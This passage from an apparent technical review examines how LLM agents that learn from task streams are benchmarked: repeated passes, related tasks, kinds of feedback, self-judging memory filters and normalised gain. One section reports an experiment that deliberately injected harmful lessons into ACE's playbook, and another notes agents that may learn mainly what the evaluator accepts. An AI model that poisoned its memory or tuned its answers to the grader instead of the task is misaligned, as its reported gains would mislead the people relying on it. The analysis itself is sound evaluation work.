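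Averaging over repeated passes raises the score even if the agent doesn't memorise a single answer. Suppose the shopping agent learns only its lesson about single-noun searches, from the fourth task. It solves 13 of the 20 tasks in the first pass and 15 in each of the next four. Its average over the five passes is 73%, compared with 65% for the first. If it also notes which boots were right for each customer, it could approach 100% without knowing anything more about the shop.

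The size of this effect varies widely. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests its method, StepLearn, in five passes over 155 WebArena tasks and 134 text-based household tasks. Its main scores are averages over all five passes, but it also reports the first pass separately. With GPT-5-mini, StepLearn solved 58.7% of the web tasks in the first pass and 59.9% on average. On the household tasks, it solved 85.1% in the first pass and 84.0% on average. Repetition can even lower scores. On the same household tasks, Agent Workflow Memory fell from 62.7% in the first pass to 53.7% in the fifth.

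StepLearn's first-pass score still mixes learning from earlier tasks with learning within a task, which isn't adaptation. After an informative step, such as an error message, the agent writes a rule that it can use at the next step. It can use the rule in other tasks only after later attempts have supported it at least twice. When Zhao and colleagues stopped the agent from using new rules within the same task, its average score on the web tasks fell by 3.1 points with GPT-5-mini and by 6.6 with a Qwen model. A stateless baseline that could also write rules during a task would show how much of StepLearn's advantage comes from earlier tasks.

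The web experiment is stricter than the rule requires. To save time, eight copies of the agent work in parallel through groups of 24 tasks, all reading the same stored memory. Lessons from a group become available only when the whole group is finished, so the 24th task can't benefit from the 23 before it. The score is still valid, but it may understate how much the agent would learn if it took the tasks one at a time.

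In *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), nearly all the improvement comes from repeating the same requests. The three work for the company that makes the memory system they tested. Their agent handles 97 requests from simulated bank customers, with four trials of each. It completes the first trial of every request before starting the second trial of any. One version is told only whether each attempt succeeded, and another also receives the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The table shows how many requests each agent solved using Mistral Large.

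| Agent | First trial | Fourth trial |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from the verdict | 5 | 14 |
| Also receives corrections | 9 | 23 |

The stateless baseline solved 6 requests in its first trials and stayed at about that level. The three agents' first-trial results are too close to tell apart, so the online protocol would show no clear gain, even though the memory already held lessons from most of the other requests by late in the first pass. The pattern was similar with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 and corrections. That agent solved 26 requests in the first trial, compared with 22 for the baseline, and 48 in the fourth.

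Tablan and colleagues argue that the memory does more than store answers, because the agent saves general rules of the form "when this happens, do that" and the simulated customer words things differently each time. They also found that one model could use the rules written by another. But they acknowledge that they did not measure performance on new types of request. They measured how well an agent handles recurring problems, which may make up most of the work at a bank with many similar customers.

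### Exploring before the first task

An agent can also learn about its environment before the test begins. In *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) first let an agent explore each WebArena site. A model invents ten users with different aims, such as a first-time visitor who wants to see what happens if a form is incomplete, and the agent acts out each role for up to 30 steps. After every action, a model compares the page before and after and writes a rule about what the action does. Another model removes obvious or repeated rules, and the agent keeps the rest in its prompt for all the tasks on that site.

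No test task contributes to these rules, so they don't violate the restriction to earlier tasks. But the agent begins the first task with a state it learned elsewhere and doesn't add to it during the stream. The result therefore measures how much prior knowledge of a site helps, which makes the experiment closer to an offline test in which the agent invents its own training tasks.

With GPT-4.1, the reported success rate rose from 30% to 35%, but the results varied widely across tasks. Success rose from 2% to 23% on tasks that involve several sites, but fell by 3 or 4 points on the shop, the shop's administration pages and the code repository. The overall gain may also be smaller than reported. Weighting the scores for each site by the number of tasks gives a baseline of about 34% instead of 30%, which leaves a gain of only about one point. The result for the smaller GPT-4o mini is more convincing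 because its rise from 12% to 18% agrees with the scores for the separate sites.

The stream score doesn't count the tokens an agent uses to explore, which Chen and colleagues put at about 7 million per site. That many may be reasonable for a site where the agent will handle thousands of requests, but not for one it will visit only twice.

### Related tasks within a stream

The rule guarantees that the agent hasn't seen the current task before, but not that it hasn't seen one just like it.

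WebArena's 812 tasks come from only 241 templates, so in any order, 571 of them (70%) arrive after another task from the same template. In the AppWorld stream that Mirtaheri and colleagues use, 21 tasks come from seven templates, so two thirds of them arrive after another from the same template.

Researchers had a similar problem with data streams long before LLM agents. If today's weather usually resembles yesterday's, a program that repeats yesterday's weather can look like a good forecaster. *Pitfalls in Benchmarking Data Stream Classification and How to Avoid Them* (Bifet et al., 2013) proposes a performance measure that accounts for this dependence between successive examples.

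Wang and colleagues dealt with it by running a second test. They first ran Agent Workflow Memory with GPT-4 on all of WebArena, and it solved 35.5% of the tasks. A baseline agent with the same model and the same view of each page but no memory solved 15.0%, so memory gave a gain of 20.5 points. The agent with memory also needed about two fewer steps per task. For the second test, they picked one task at random from each template and ran both agents on those 197 tasks. The agent with memory solved 33.2% and the baseline solved 20.5%, a gain of 12.7 points. Here are the gains in percentage points for each site.

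| Website | All tasks | One task per template |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | 13.6 | 14.1 |
| Shop administration | 14.3 | 11.5 |
| Discussion forum | 30.7 | 29.1 |
| Code repository | 12.8 | 4.5 |
| Maps | 17.8 | 10.8 |
| Overall, as reported | 20.5 | 12.7 |

The second test shows that the agent learned more than how to repeat a template. Most of the drop comes from the code repository and the maps, where closely related tasks seem to have helped most. The gains on the shop and the forum hardly changed, although the forum had only 24 tasks in the second test, so a single task changes its score by about four points.

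We can't attribute the whole difference between 20.5 and 12.7 to related tasks. The 20.5 is probably too high, because the baseline's scores on the separate sites imply an overall score of about 18%, not 15.0%, and so a gain of about 17 points. The second test also has only a quarter as many tasks, so the agent has less experience to draw on, and the early tasks, which it attempts with an almost empty memory, make up a larger share of the score. A fairer comparison would use another 197 tasks that come from about 60 templates with all their variants. The two streams would then be equally long and differ mainly in how much they repeat.

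These 2024 results used a model that is now old, and the gain depends strongly on the model. When Zhao and colleagues ran Agent Workflow Memory as a comparison for StepLearn, it scored 49.6% with GPT-5-mini, only 3.1 points above the same model without learning across tasks. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, it scored 48.0%, compared with 25.0% without such learning. Both comparisons use averages over five passes, so they include tasks the agent had already seen.

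Including related tasks is reasonable if they resemble the agent's future work, but the score becomes misleading when the stream repeats itself more than that work does. Experimenters can help readers judge this by reporting the gain on the first task from each template separately from the gain on later tasks from the same template.

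## Learning without an answer key

An agent needs some evidence of which attempts worked before it can learn from them. How much it gets varies among papers that describe an agent as learning "without ground truth". In some, the agent doesn't see the correct answers but is still told whether it passed, while in others it has only its own answer.

### Five kinds of feedback

From most to least informative about success, an agent may receive:

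1. The correct answer or a full reference solution. After ordering the wrong boots, the shopping agent finds out which pair was right.
2. A grader's pass or fail. The agent finds out that the order was wrong, but not why.
3. Execution feedback. The agent sees the order confirmation.
4. Self-judgment. A model decides whether the order was right.
5. Its own output alone. The agent writes lessons from what it did, with no verdict of any kind.

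When a question has many possible answers, the correct answer gives an agent much more information than a verdict of right or wrong. The financial labelling questions that Ye and colleagues used, for example, have 12 possible tags. The correct answer identifies the tag, while a verdict of "wrong" still leaves 11 possibilities.

The ranking covers only what the feedback reveals about success. An error message that names a missing field can be more useful for fixing a mistake than a bare "fail".

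Execution feedback can also teach an agent something its model doesn't know, such as how the outdoor shop's search engine behaves, which self-judgment alone can't do. *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, a theoretical study of models that train on their own judgments, assumes that such training can't create information the model lacks. The training may still help, because models are often better at checking an answer than at producing one, and a model can learn to favor the answers it would approve. The study is about changing weights, but the same limit applies to notes an agent writes about its own answers.

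Many agents receive more than one kind of feedback. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), for example, an agent working on WebArena saw how each website responded, and a model then judged every attempt. The table shows which feedback the agent, or the component that writes its lessons, received in the main studies.

| Study and setting | What the agent could learn from |
|---|---|
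| Zhang and colleagues on finance, with labels | The correct answer, next to its own |
| Tablan and colleagues, with corrections | A verdict and, after a failure, the correct sequence of actions |
| Mirtaheri and colleagues | A verdict, a reward and a comment from the grader |
| Wu and colleagues | Right or wrong |
| Zhang and colleagues on AppWorld, without labels | The results of running its code |
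| Wang and colleagues on WebArena; Ouyang and colleagues | The web pages and a model's verdict |
| Suzgun and colleagues | Its own answers and its own assessment of them |
| Zhang and colleagues on finance, without labels | Its own reasoning and answer |

Both of ACE's entries without labels are uncertain. The AppWorld prompt for the reflector, the component that draws the lessons, has separate slots for the reference code and the benchmark's test results. Zhang and colleagues write that the runs without labels relied on signals such as whether the code ran successfully, but they don't say whether they removed the test results along with the reference code. If they didn't, the agent still had the benchmark's grading to learn from.

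The doubt about finance comes from the program that Zhang and colleagues released. One setting keeps ground truth out of the reflection, but another sets a maximum number of reflection rounds "for incorrect answers", which suggests that the program checks each answer first. An extra round of reflection could then reveal that the answer was wrong. This is only a clue about how the code works, and the paper's experiments may have run differently.

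*Navigating the Cost-Performance Pareto Frontier of Test-Time LLM Agent Adaptation* describes its feedback more clearly. It compares methods that learn from "verifiable feedback", such as right-or-wrong signals and unit tests, which it distinguishes from ground-truth training data. Its agents never see an answer key, but they need a grader that can check whether an answer is correct.

### ACE on two finance benchmarks

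Zhang and colleagues' four ACE runs on finance questions separate the effect of labels (correct answers that the reflector can see) from the effect of the protocol. The table shows average accuracy on two benchmarks. The stateless baseline, DeepSeek-V3.1 with no playbook, averaged 69.1%.

| | With labels | Without labels | Effect of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 81.9 | 77.1 | 4.8 |
| Online | 76.6 | 72.9 | 3.7 |
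| Offline minus online | 5.3 | 4.2 | |

The difference between the protocols isn't due to timing alone, since only the offline agent could go over its questions more than once.

The results differ greatly between the two benchmarks, although on these averages ACE seems to keep more than half of its gain without labels. In FiNER, the agent has to choose the right tag for a number in a company's financial report, and in Formula it has to do calculations with financial data. The next table shows each score with its gain over the baseline, and includes Dynamic Cheatsheet, which Zhang and colleagues ran on the same questions.

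| | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless baseline | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| ACE offline, with labels | 78.3 (+7.6) | 85.5 (+18.0) |
| ACE offline, without labels | 71.1 (+0.4) | 83.0 (+15.5) |
| ACE online, with labels | 76.7 (+6.0) | 76.5 (+9.0) |
| ACE online, without labels | 67.3 (−3.4) | 78.5 (+11.0) |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet online, with labels | 74.2 (+3.5) | 69.5 (+2.0) |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet online, without labels | 68.3 (−2.4) | 62.5 (−5.0) |

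On FiNER, labels raised ACE's score by 7.2 points offline and 9.4 online. Without them, ACE gained almost nothing offline and fell below the baseline online. On Formula, labels added only 2.5 points offline, and the online agent scored 2 points higher without them. That 2-point difference could easily be chance. All the Formula scores are multiples of half a point, which would be consistent with a 200-question test, where 2 points is four questions.

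Dynamic Cheatsheet gained on both benchmarks with labels and lost on both without them.

### Testing the explanation

Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to poor feedback. They argue that misleading lessons can degrade an agent's context when it has neither correct answers nor reliable signals from its environment. They expect ACE to do well where it can learn from code execution or from whether a formula is correct.

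FiNER fits this explanation. Suppose a company reports that it can borrow up to $500 million under a credit line, and the model tags the number as the face amount of a debt instead of the credit line's maximum. This error doesn't crash a program or return an empty page, so the reflector can judge the tag only by the model's own reasoning for choosing it.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the online test without labels on three more models. Not all of them lost accuracy on FiNER, as they should have if the lack of feedback there explained the earlier loss. Dynamic Cheatsheet also lost accuracy on Formula with at least one of the models, which shouldn't have happened if Formula provided usable feedback of its own. The table shows the change from each model's own baseline, in percentage points.

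| Model | ACE, FiNER | ACE, Formula | Dynamic Cheatsheet, FiNER | Dynamic Cheatsheet, Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −3.4 | +11.0 | −2.4 | −5.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +3.9 | +13.5 | −10.8 | −5.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | +1.7 | +6.0 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +1.1 | not reported | −3.5 | not reported |

ACE improved in six of the seven tests, with its one loss coming with DeepSeek-V3.1, while Dynamic Cheatsheet got worse in all seven. How an agent turns experience into lessons therefore seems to matter at least as much as the benchmark. Dynamic Cheatsheet's full rewrites may have erased useful notes, but that can't fully explain its losses, because it improved on both benchmarks when it had labels.

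The offline runs also test whether Formula provides its own feedback. If it does, labels should add less on Formula than on FiNER. They did with DeepSeek-V3.1, but with GPT-OSS-120B they added 4.5 points on Formula and 4.1 on FiNER, and with GPT-5.1 they added 8.0 on Formula and 2.8 on FiNER.

The two benchmarks may instead differ in what an agent has to learn. A model can spot an arithmetic slip or start checking its units without seeing the answer. But reviewing its own answer won't supply a missing fact, such as which of two similar tags accountants use for a credit line. *Navigating the Cost-Performance Pareto Frontier* found that, in agents that do receive verdicts, adaptation helped most when tasks needed better reasoning with existing knowledge and helped little when they required new facts. This account fits ACE's larger gains on Formula, which appear in nine of the ten comparisons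 across models, protocols and labels, but it doesn't explain why only DeepSeek-V3.1 lost accuracy on FiNER.

The prompts' wording may have contributed. The published FiNER prompt instructs the reflector to diagnose why the model's reasoning went wrong by comparing its answer with the correct one. The prompt for the curator, which writes the playbook entries, states that the reflection is based on ground-truth answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 answers about 70% of the questions correctly, so a reflector that follows this instruction without labels has to invent a fault in most cases, and the curator's prompt presents that fault as based on the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they changed the prompts for the runs without labels. Repeating those runs with neutral prompts would show how much the wording matters.

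### Weak and harmful reflections

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much ACE depends on good reflections, using FiNER and the offline protocol. They first varied the reflector model while keeping DeepSeek-V3.1 in the other two roles. Accuracy was 76.6% with the weaker GPT-OSS-120B as reflector, 78.3% with DeepSeek-V3.1, and 78.5% with GPT-5.1.

They then replaced the reflector at regular intervals with one instructed to write harmful lessons. One harmful reflection in every 50 steps lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, one in 10 by 1.3 points, and one in 5 by 2.2 points. When every reflection was harmful, accuracy fell to 66.7%, 4 points below the baseline.

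ACE can therefore tolerate some bad lessons if most are good. But the starting score of 78.3% is the score with labels, so the remaining reflections could presumably still use the correct answers. Without labels, any reflection may be wrong, and ACE's score fell 7.2 points under the same protocol, more than three times the drop from making every fifth reflection harmful.

Deliberately harmful entries may also be easier to resist than accidental mistakes. Some of them contradict the rest of the playbook, and a reflector given the correct answer can mark an entry as harmful after it misleads the model. A plausible but wrong rule about credit lines may contradict nothing in the playbook, and a reflector without labels has no basis for marking it as harmful.

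### How self-judgment fills a memory with mistakes

Some agents, including Agent Workflow Memory, judge their own attempts to decide what to store. The share of mistakes that is stored depends on the agent as well as the judge.

Suppose the agent succeeds with probability s, and the judge accepts good attempts at rate a and bad ones at rate b. Then sa of all attempts are good and accepted, and (1 − s)b are bad and accepted. The share of stored attempts that are wrong is

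(1 − s)b / (sa + (1 − s)b)

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good attempts and 20% of bad ones. If the agent succeeds 40% of the time, then out of 100 attempts the judge accepts 36 of the 40 good ones and 12 of the 60 bad ones, so a quarter of the attempts in memory are bad. If the agent succeeds only 10% of the time, the same judge accepts 9 of the 10 good attempts and 18 of the 90 bad ones, so 67% of the attempts in memory are bad. Bad attempts outnumber good ones in memory whenever the agent's success rate s is below b / (a + b), where a and b are the fractions of good and bad attempts the judge accepts. For this judge, that threshold is about 18%.

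The formula also covers other kinds of feedback. A perfect grader has b = 0 and lets no mistakes through. An agent that stores everything it does has a = b = 1, so the wrong share equals its failure rate. At a success rate of 10%, storing everything gives a wrong share of 90%, and the judge in the example reduces it to 67%. Reducing it to 10% would require a judge that accepts only about 1% of bad attempts.

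Stored entries can in turn change how often the agent succeeds. If bad examples lower its success rate from 40% to 30%, the share of new entries that are wrong rises from 25% to 34%. If good examples raise the success rate to 60%, that share falls to 13%. The same judge could help a strong agent improve and make a weak one worse. ACE's small gains with Llama-3.3-70B are consistent with this, and Zhang and colleagues attribute them to the noisier reflections of weaker models.

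The calculation assumes that a and b are the same for every task, which is probably optimistic. If a model orders the wrong boots because it misread the request, it may well misread it again when judging the order. The judge is then most likely to accept bad attempts on the tasks that the agent often fails.

An agent can still learn a correct lesson from a failed attempt. For example, an agent that places an order without using the size filter may still learn a correct routine for searching and paying. The share of wrong lessons can therefore be lower than the share of failed attempts.

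### How accurate are the judges?

Few studies report both a and b, but *REMem* (2026), which tests a memory system for language agents, gives enough detail to work them out. It compares a model's verdicts with human ones on 100 answers from LoCoMo, a benchmark about long conversations. The humans accepted 71 answers and rejected 29. The model rejected two of the 71. It also accepted five of the 29, mostly because it missed cases where a list was incomplete or a time was wrong. So a is 69 out of 71, or 97%, and b is 5 out of 29, or 17%.

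Of the 74 answers the judge accepted, only 5 (7%) were wrong. But if the agent answered only 10% of questions correctly, 61% of the answers the same judge accepted into memory would be wrong. This judge also had to grade only answers to questions, which is probably easier than deciding whether a long series of clicks achieved its goal.

Ouyang and colleagues measured a judge's accuracy on that second kind of task. In their method, ReasoningBank, the judge is a model that labels each attempt as a success or a failure using only the request and the record of the attempt. The agent then writes strategies from the apparent successes and warnings from the apparent failures, and retrieves the most relevant ones for each new task. On WebArena's shopping site, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, 72.7% of the labels were correct.

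How much of a filtered memory is wrong depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes, as well as on this accuracy figure. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time. A lenient judge that accepts 95% of good attempts and 50% of bad ones is 72.5% accurate, and 34% of what it accepts is wrong. A strict judge that accepts 50% of good attempts and 5% of bad ones is also 72.5% accurate, but 9% of what it accepts is wrong. The strict judge discards half of the good attempts, which may be acceptable in a long stream of tasks. For an agent like ReasoningBank that learns from every attempt, the share of wrong labels is the judge's error rate, here about 27%, however often the agent succeeds.

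Ouyang and colleagues then tested how much the judge's errors matter. They replaced its verdicts with the true outcomes and randomly flipped a fraction of them to simulate judges that were 50% to 100% accurate. The agent did best with the unaltered true outcomes, but its success rate hardly changed between 70% and 90% accuracy.

That result is encouraging for self-judgment, but random errors are probably less harmful than those of a real judge. A judge that accepts every order with a confirmation page will approve all such orders placed without the size filter, so the agent will keep storing the same bad routine. A judge that errs at random 30% of the time would reject most of these orders. A fairer simulation would flip the labels of similar attempts together.

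Even with its imperfect judge, ReasoningBank improved on an agent without memory. Over 684 WebArena tasks, the success rate rose from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These agents already solved at least 40% of the tasks without memory, a success rate at which the formula predicts moderate pollution, and they could also learn from how the websites responded.

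Learning from apparent failures seems to have helped. On the shopping site, the agent solved 39.0% of the tasks without memory, 46.5% when it learned only from apparent successes, and 49.7% when it learned from both. Adding apparent failures lowered Agent Workflow Memory's score from 44.4% to 42.2%, possibly because it extracts routines to follow and has no separate way to record what to avoid. The site has 187 tasks, so the gain was about six tasks and the drop about four.

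### When a correct verdict isn't enough

An agent with a perfect judge would know when it had failed, but it would still have to work out why. This is a central theme of Yusen Hu's *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026), a Carnegie Mellon University master's thesis on agents that face each task only once, as they would if their actions had lasting consequences.

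The thesis begins with AppWorld, where related tasks and familiar interfaces recur. Yusen Hu built two variants of ACE in which the component that improves the playbook also carries its own learned state from task to task. One of them started with experience from offline retries. Neither reliably beat ACE without this learned state. In a test with a smaller model, one variant produced a much larger playbook and scored lower.

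Yusen Hu then tested ACE-style adaptation on Toolathlon, a harder benchmark with more varied tools, and found no consistent improvement over agents that didn't adapt. The experiment couldn't show why, so Hu built an automated audit that examines a benchmark's internal files and the records of agents' attempts, and applied it to 74 tasks that agents often failed. The audit found problems with the benchmark in all 74 tasks, and in 35 of them it also found well-supported faults in the agent's behaviour.

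Yusen Hu chose tasks with many failures, which are more likely to be defective because defects make agents fail. The thesis says that the sample can't provide an estimate for all of Toolathlon. A defect in a task also may not be why a particular attempt failed, so the audit doesn't prove that defects prevented ACE from helping.

But it does show how a verdict can mislead an agent. Suppose a test in the outdoor shop asks for the cheapest tent, and the grader accepts only a tent that has since sold out. The agent sorts by price and orders the cheapest tent available. The grader applies its rule correctly, but the agent fails a task it should have passed. The agent may then write "Don't rely on sorting by price" and carry that bad advice into every later task.

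*Verifying the Verifiers* (Hu, Shukla and Huang) describes the same danger for agents that update their weights. Benchmarks show that a coding agent failed, but not whether the cause was the agent, an ambiguous request, an unreliable test or a broken environment. If reinforcement learning treats every failure as the agent's mistake, it trains the model on noise.

When the agent is at fault, the visible error may still come long after its cause. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) introduces faults at different stages of an agent's use of software tools and labels the stage where each failure began. When the experimenters repaired that stage, 72.4% of the failed cases succeeded. The rest still failed despite labels made to locate the fault, and an agent that sees only a pass or fail result has much less information about where it went wrong.

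*Beyond Function Calling* (2026) tested agents with unreliable tools. After a failure, the agents most often tried the same tool again, in 44% to 76% of cases, depending on the model. But agents that had failed could often recover when the experimenters told them what was wrong with their tools. They had the skills to deal with the problem and mainly needed a diagnosis.

One remedy is to diagnose failures before learning from them. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) has a model write a factual report on each failed attempt that identifies the step where things went wrong, quotes the evidence word for word, and states whether the agent was responsible. The agent is responsible if it responded badly to an ordinary obstacle, but not if a server broke. This should keep some false lessons out of the learned state. However, the instructions call the grader's result "authoritative", which gives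 the model little reason to question the grade. It would probably still attribute the tent failure to the shopping agent.

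## Measuring improvement along a stream

If an agent learns from a stream, it should solve more of the later tasks than it would have solved at the start. Its success rate along the stream depends on both this improvement and the difficulty of the tasks. A plot of the success rate can therefore rise because the later tasks are easier, or fall while the agent is learning because they are harder.

In the outdoor shop, an agent with no memory might solve seven of ten easy tasks and three of ten hard ones. If the hard tasks come first, its success rate rises from 30% to 70%, although it has learned nothing. An agent that takes notes might solve eight of the easy tasks and six of the hard ones. If the easy tasks come first, its success rate falls from 80% to 60%, even though it solves twice as many hard tasks as it would without notes.

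The stateless baseline corrects for this. If sₜ is the learning agent's score on task t and bₜ is the baseline's score on the same task, the gain on that task is

gₜ = sₜ − bₜ

and the gain on the stream is the average of these differences. A hard task lowers both scores, so its difficulty largely cancels out. The agent with notes solves 14 of the 20 tasks and the baseline solves 10, so the gain is 20 percentage points. The baseline also corrects for the strength of the model, since a strong model can score 90% on a stream without learning anything from it.

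Experimenters need to run the baseline more than once. If chance shifts the agent's score and the baseline's by about 3 points each, it shifts the difference between them by about √(3² + 3²) = 4.2 points.

### Gain as a share of the room for improvement

An agent whose baseline is 90% can gain at most 10 points, while one whose baseline is 40% can gain 60. To compare them, Asawa and colleagues use normalised gain, a measure with a precedent in education research:

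normalised gain = (S − B) / (S_max − B)

S is the learning agent's average score, B is the baseline's, and S_max is the highest possible score. An agent that improves from 40% to 55% has a gain of 15 points and a normalised gain of 15/60, or 25%. One that improves from 80% to 90% gains only 10 points, but its normalised gain is 10/20, or 50%, because it eliminates half of its failures.

The measure becomes unstable when the baseline is high. With a baseline of 95%, one extra point is a normalised gain of 20%. An agent that falls from 90% to 80% has a normalised gain of −100%.

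### Six streams with something to discover

*Continual Learning Bench*, from June 2026, applies this measure to streams whose tasks share a hidden structure. Two or three experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and that experience should help with them. Asawa and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and memory system, running all but one five times. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full record of earlier tasks left in its prompt, was also one of the simplest. The table gives this combination's average score per task on each stream's own scale.

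| Stream | Tasks | What the agent can discover | Baseline | With history | Maximum | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which channels exist, including silent ones | 0.22 | 0.41 | 1 | 24% |
| Bug fixing | 19 | How two code repositories are organised | 0.37 | 0.51 | 1 | 23% |
| Disease survival | 20 | Which factors predict survival across studies | 0.029 | 0.038 | 0.162 | 7% |
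| Database questions | 40 | How the database names and stores things | 0.16 | 0.38 | 1 | 25% |
| Poker | 120 | Each opponent's fixed strategy | 2.64 | 2.83 | 9.49 | 3% |
| Sales forecasts | 12 | How demand grows by product and city | 0.43 | 0.83 | 1 | 71% |

The average normalised gain is 25.4%. Nearly half of it comes from the sales stream, and the other five streams average 16%. In the sales stream, each task supplies one year of data from one of three shops, and the agent has to forecast demand at all three. The baseline never has the other shops' figures, so an agent could improve a lot just by keeping the data from earlier tasks.

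On the database stream, the score for a correct answer is the fraction of a 15-query budget that the agent has left. To reach the maximum of 1, the agent would have to give 40 correct answers without making any queries, including the first answer, when it knows nothing about the database. Even a perfect learner would score below 1, so the 25.4% doesn't mean that the agent learned a quarter of what it could have.

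Gain also needs to be read alongside the score. On the disease stream, Sonnet with a notepad had the largest gain of all twelve systems but the lowest score. Its baseline was so poor that even with this gain, it predicted survival worse than always guessing the average would.

Asawa and colleagues ran each baseline only once, and their error margins for gain leave out noise in the baseline, which can be large. In poker, the baselines of the five GPT-5.4 systems ranged from 65 to 142 units of profit over the same 120 hands, although none of them remembered anything from one hand to the next. Differences in their prompts may explain some of this spread, but small gains in poker are still not reliable evidence of learning.

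### Plain history and managed memory

Five of the twelve systems use GPT-5.4, which makes them the easiest to compare.

| Memory system | Normalised gain | Cost of one run through all six streams |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0: retrieves the ten most relevant memories | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| Full history in the prompt | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Codex: condenses a long history automatically | 14.6% | $27.2 |
| ACE: maintains a playbook | 8.6% | $62.8 |
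| Notepad: the model rewrites its own notes | 7.8% | $14.3 |

Plain history did better than three of the four alternatives and tied with Mem0, though its margin of error is 9.1 points. With Sonnet, plain history beat the notepad (18.2%) and Claude Code (23.9%), Anthropic's coding agent. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did slightly better than plain history (9.4% versus 6.2%).

ACE cost the most of the twelve systems. It gained almost nothing on the radio stream, where plain history with the same model raised the average score from 0.22 to 0.51. The agent has to keep reporting a transmitter's exact frequency even when the transmitter is silent for many scans. ACE may have gained so little because its reflections kept general advice about monitoring and dropped the frequencies.

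Memory can also do harm. In poker, the notepad reduced Sonnet's average profit from 2.64 to 0.96 units per hand.

These agents do see their rewards, except on the disease stream, but they can read too much into them. In one sales run, an agent gave two nearly identical scores more weight than the years of sales data it had seen. After scoring 0.945, it concluded that its forecasts for New York had been too high and predicted flat sales of about 228 king-size bed frames a year. After scoring 0.936, it decided that the new forecast was too low and predicted growth from 321 to 580 over five years.

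*ContinualSkillBench* measures the value of history separately from that of written skills. Its five streams cover law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. After each task, the agent receives the evaluator's feedback and may create or revise skills. Learning raised the average score over the stateless baseline in 13 of 15 combinations of model and field, from about 44 to 51 points out of 100.

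A further test covered two models and three fields. Agents that kept their history and feedback but couldn't write skills averaged 58.5, compared with 58.2 for agents that could and 46.9 for the baseline. Skills raised the score in five of six comparisons on answers that had to match exactly and tied in the other, but lowered it in five of six on open-ended answers. A saved procedure may help an agent give an answer in the required form but make it less flexible when there are many good answers.

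Some of the improvement may come from learning what the evaluator accepts. In healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex went from 32% to 86% on exact-match questions, with or without skills. This gain is large for medical knowledge learned from a few dozen tasks, but plausible if the agent had mostly been giving answers in the wrong form.

The averages of 58.5 and 58.2 count only tasks on which every version produced a valid output, and this choice can change a result. In law, GPT-4o's score across all 100 tasks fell slightly with learning, from 28.6 to 28.0, but it rose from 32.5 to 39.5 on the tasks with valid outputs.

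The short streams in both benchmarks, between 12 and 120 tasks, favour plain history. An agent that works for a year can't keep every record in its prompt, so it has to select or summarise. GPT-4o had trouble with this even over 100 tasks, writing more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but using them less often.

### Streams without ground truth

*AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents execution feedback and lets them judge their own work, but provides no ground truth. The August 2026 experiment uses 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks: AppWorld, BFCL (calling software functions), BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed set of documents), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions), SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) and Tau2 (customer support for a telecom company).

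Yan and colleagues arrange these tasks in three kinds of stream. In a single-benchmark stream, the agent starts each benchmark with an empty memory. In a sequential stream, it works through the six benchmarks one after another and keeps its memory throughout. In a mixed stream, it receives all 300 tasks shuffled together. They test five methods on each kind of stream: ACE, ReasoningBank, A-Mem (which links related memories), AutoSkill (which stores skills), and a "harness" method that revises the prompt, skills and memory together.

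The table shows gains in percentage points, averaged over the five methods and three task orders.

| Model | Baseline | Single benchmark | Sequential | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45.8 | −0.35 | −0.78 | −0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.6 | +2.71 | +1.98 | +2.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.9 | +1.75 | +1.05 | +0.90 |
| All three | | +1.37 | +0.75 | +0.90 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that a model must be capable enough to learn from itself, because a weak model fills its memory with failures. This agrees with the earlier calculation of how self-judgment pollutes a memory, but the results on individual benchmarks don't fit the conclusion well. GPT-5.4 solved only one of the 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam at baseline, so it had almost no successes to learn from, yet it averaged four correct answers with learning. On AppWorld, where its baseline was 45%, learning lowered its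 score by about 6 points.

For each of the two stronger models, most of the overall gain comes from one benchmark. Gemini rose from 34% to an average of 44% on BrowseComp-Plus, and without that benchmark its overall gain falls from 2.4 points to about 0.7. Opus rose from 80% to 87% on Tau2, and without Tau2 its overall gain falls from 1.2 points to about 0.2.

Each model has one baseline score per benchmark, which is used for all five methods, three kinds of stream and three orders. Each baseline score appears to come from a single run. If Gemini scored low by chance in that run on BrowseComp-Plus, all fifteen of its averages overstate the gain over the baseline by the same amount. Fourteen of the fifteen are above the baseline, but they are not independent evidence of improvement.

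Learning may also save money without raising the score. In one evaluation, ReasoningBank cut Gemini's cost per task to 64% of the baseline's, but A-Mem raised GPT-5.4's to 577%.

### The same tasks in a different order

The average gains in *AgentStream* are around one point, but in some of the widest spreads, a single method's score on a single benchmark varies by tens of points depending on task order.

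| Model and method | Stream | Benchmark | Baseline | Score in each of the three orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with A-Mem | Single | Tau2 | 50 | 12, 54, 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with harness | Sequential | Tau2 | 80 | 94, 42, 86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with A-Mem | Single | BFCL | 58 | 62, 26, 74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with harness | Mixed | BrowseComp-Plus | 34 | 20, 42, 52 |

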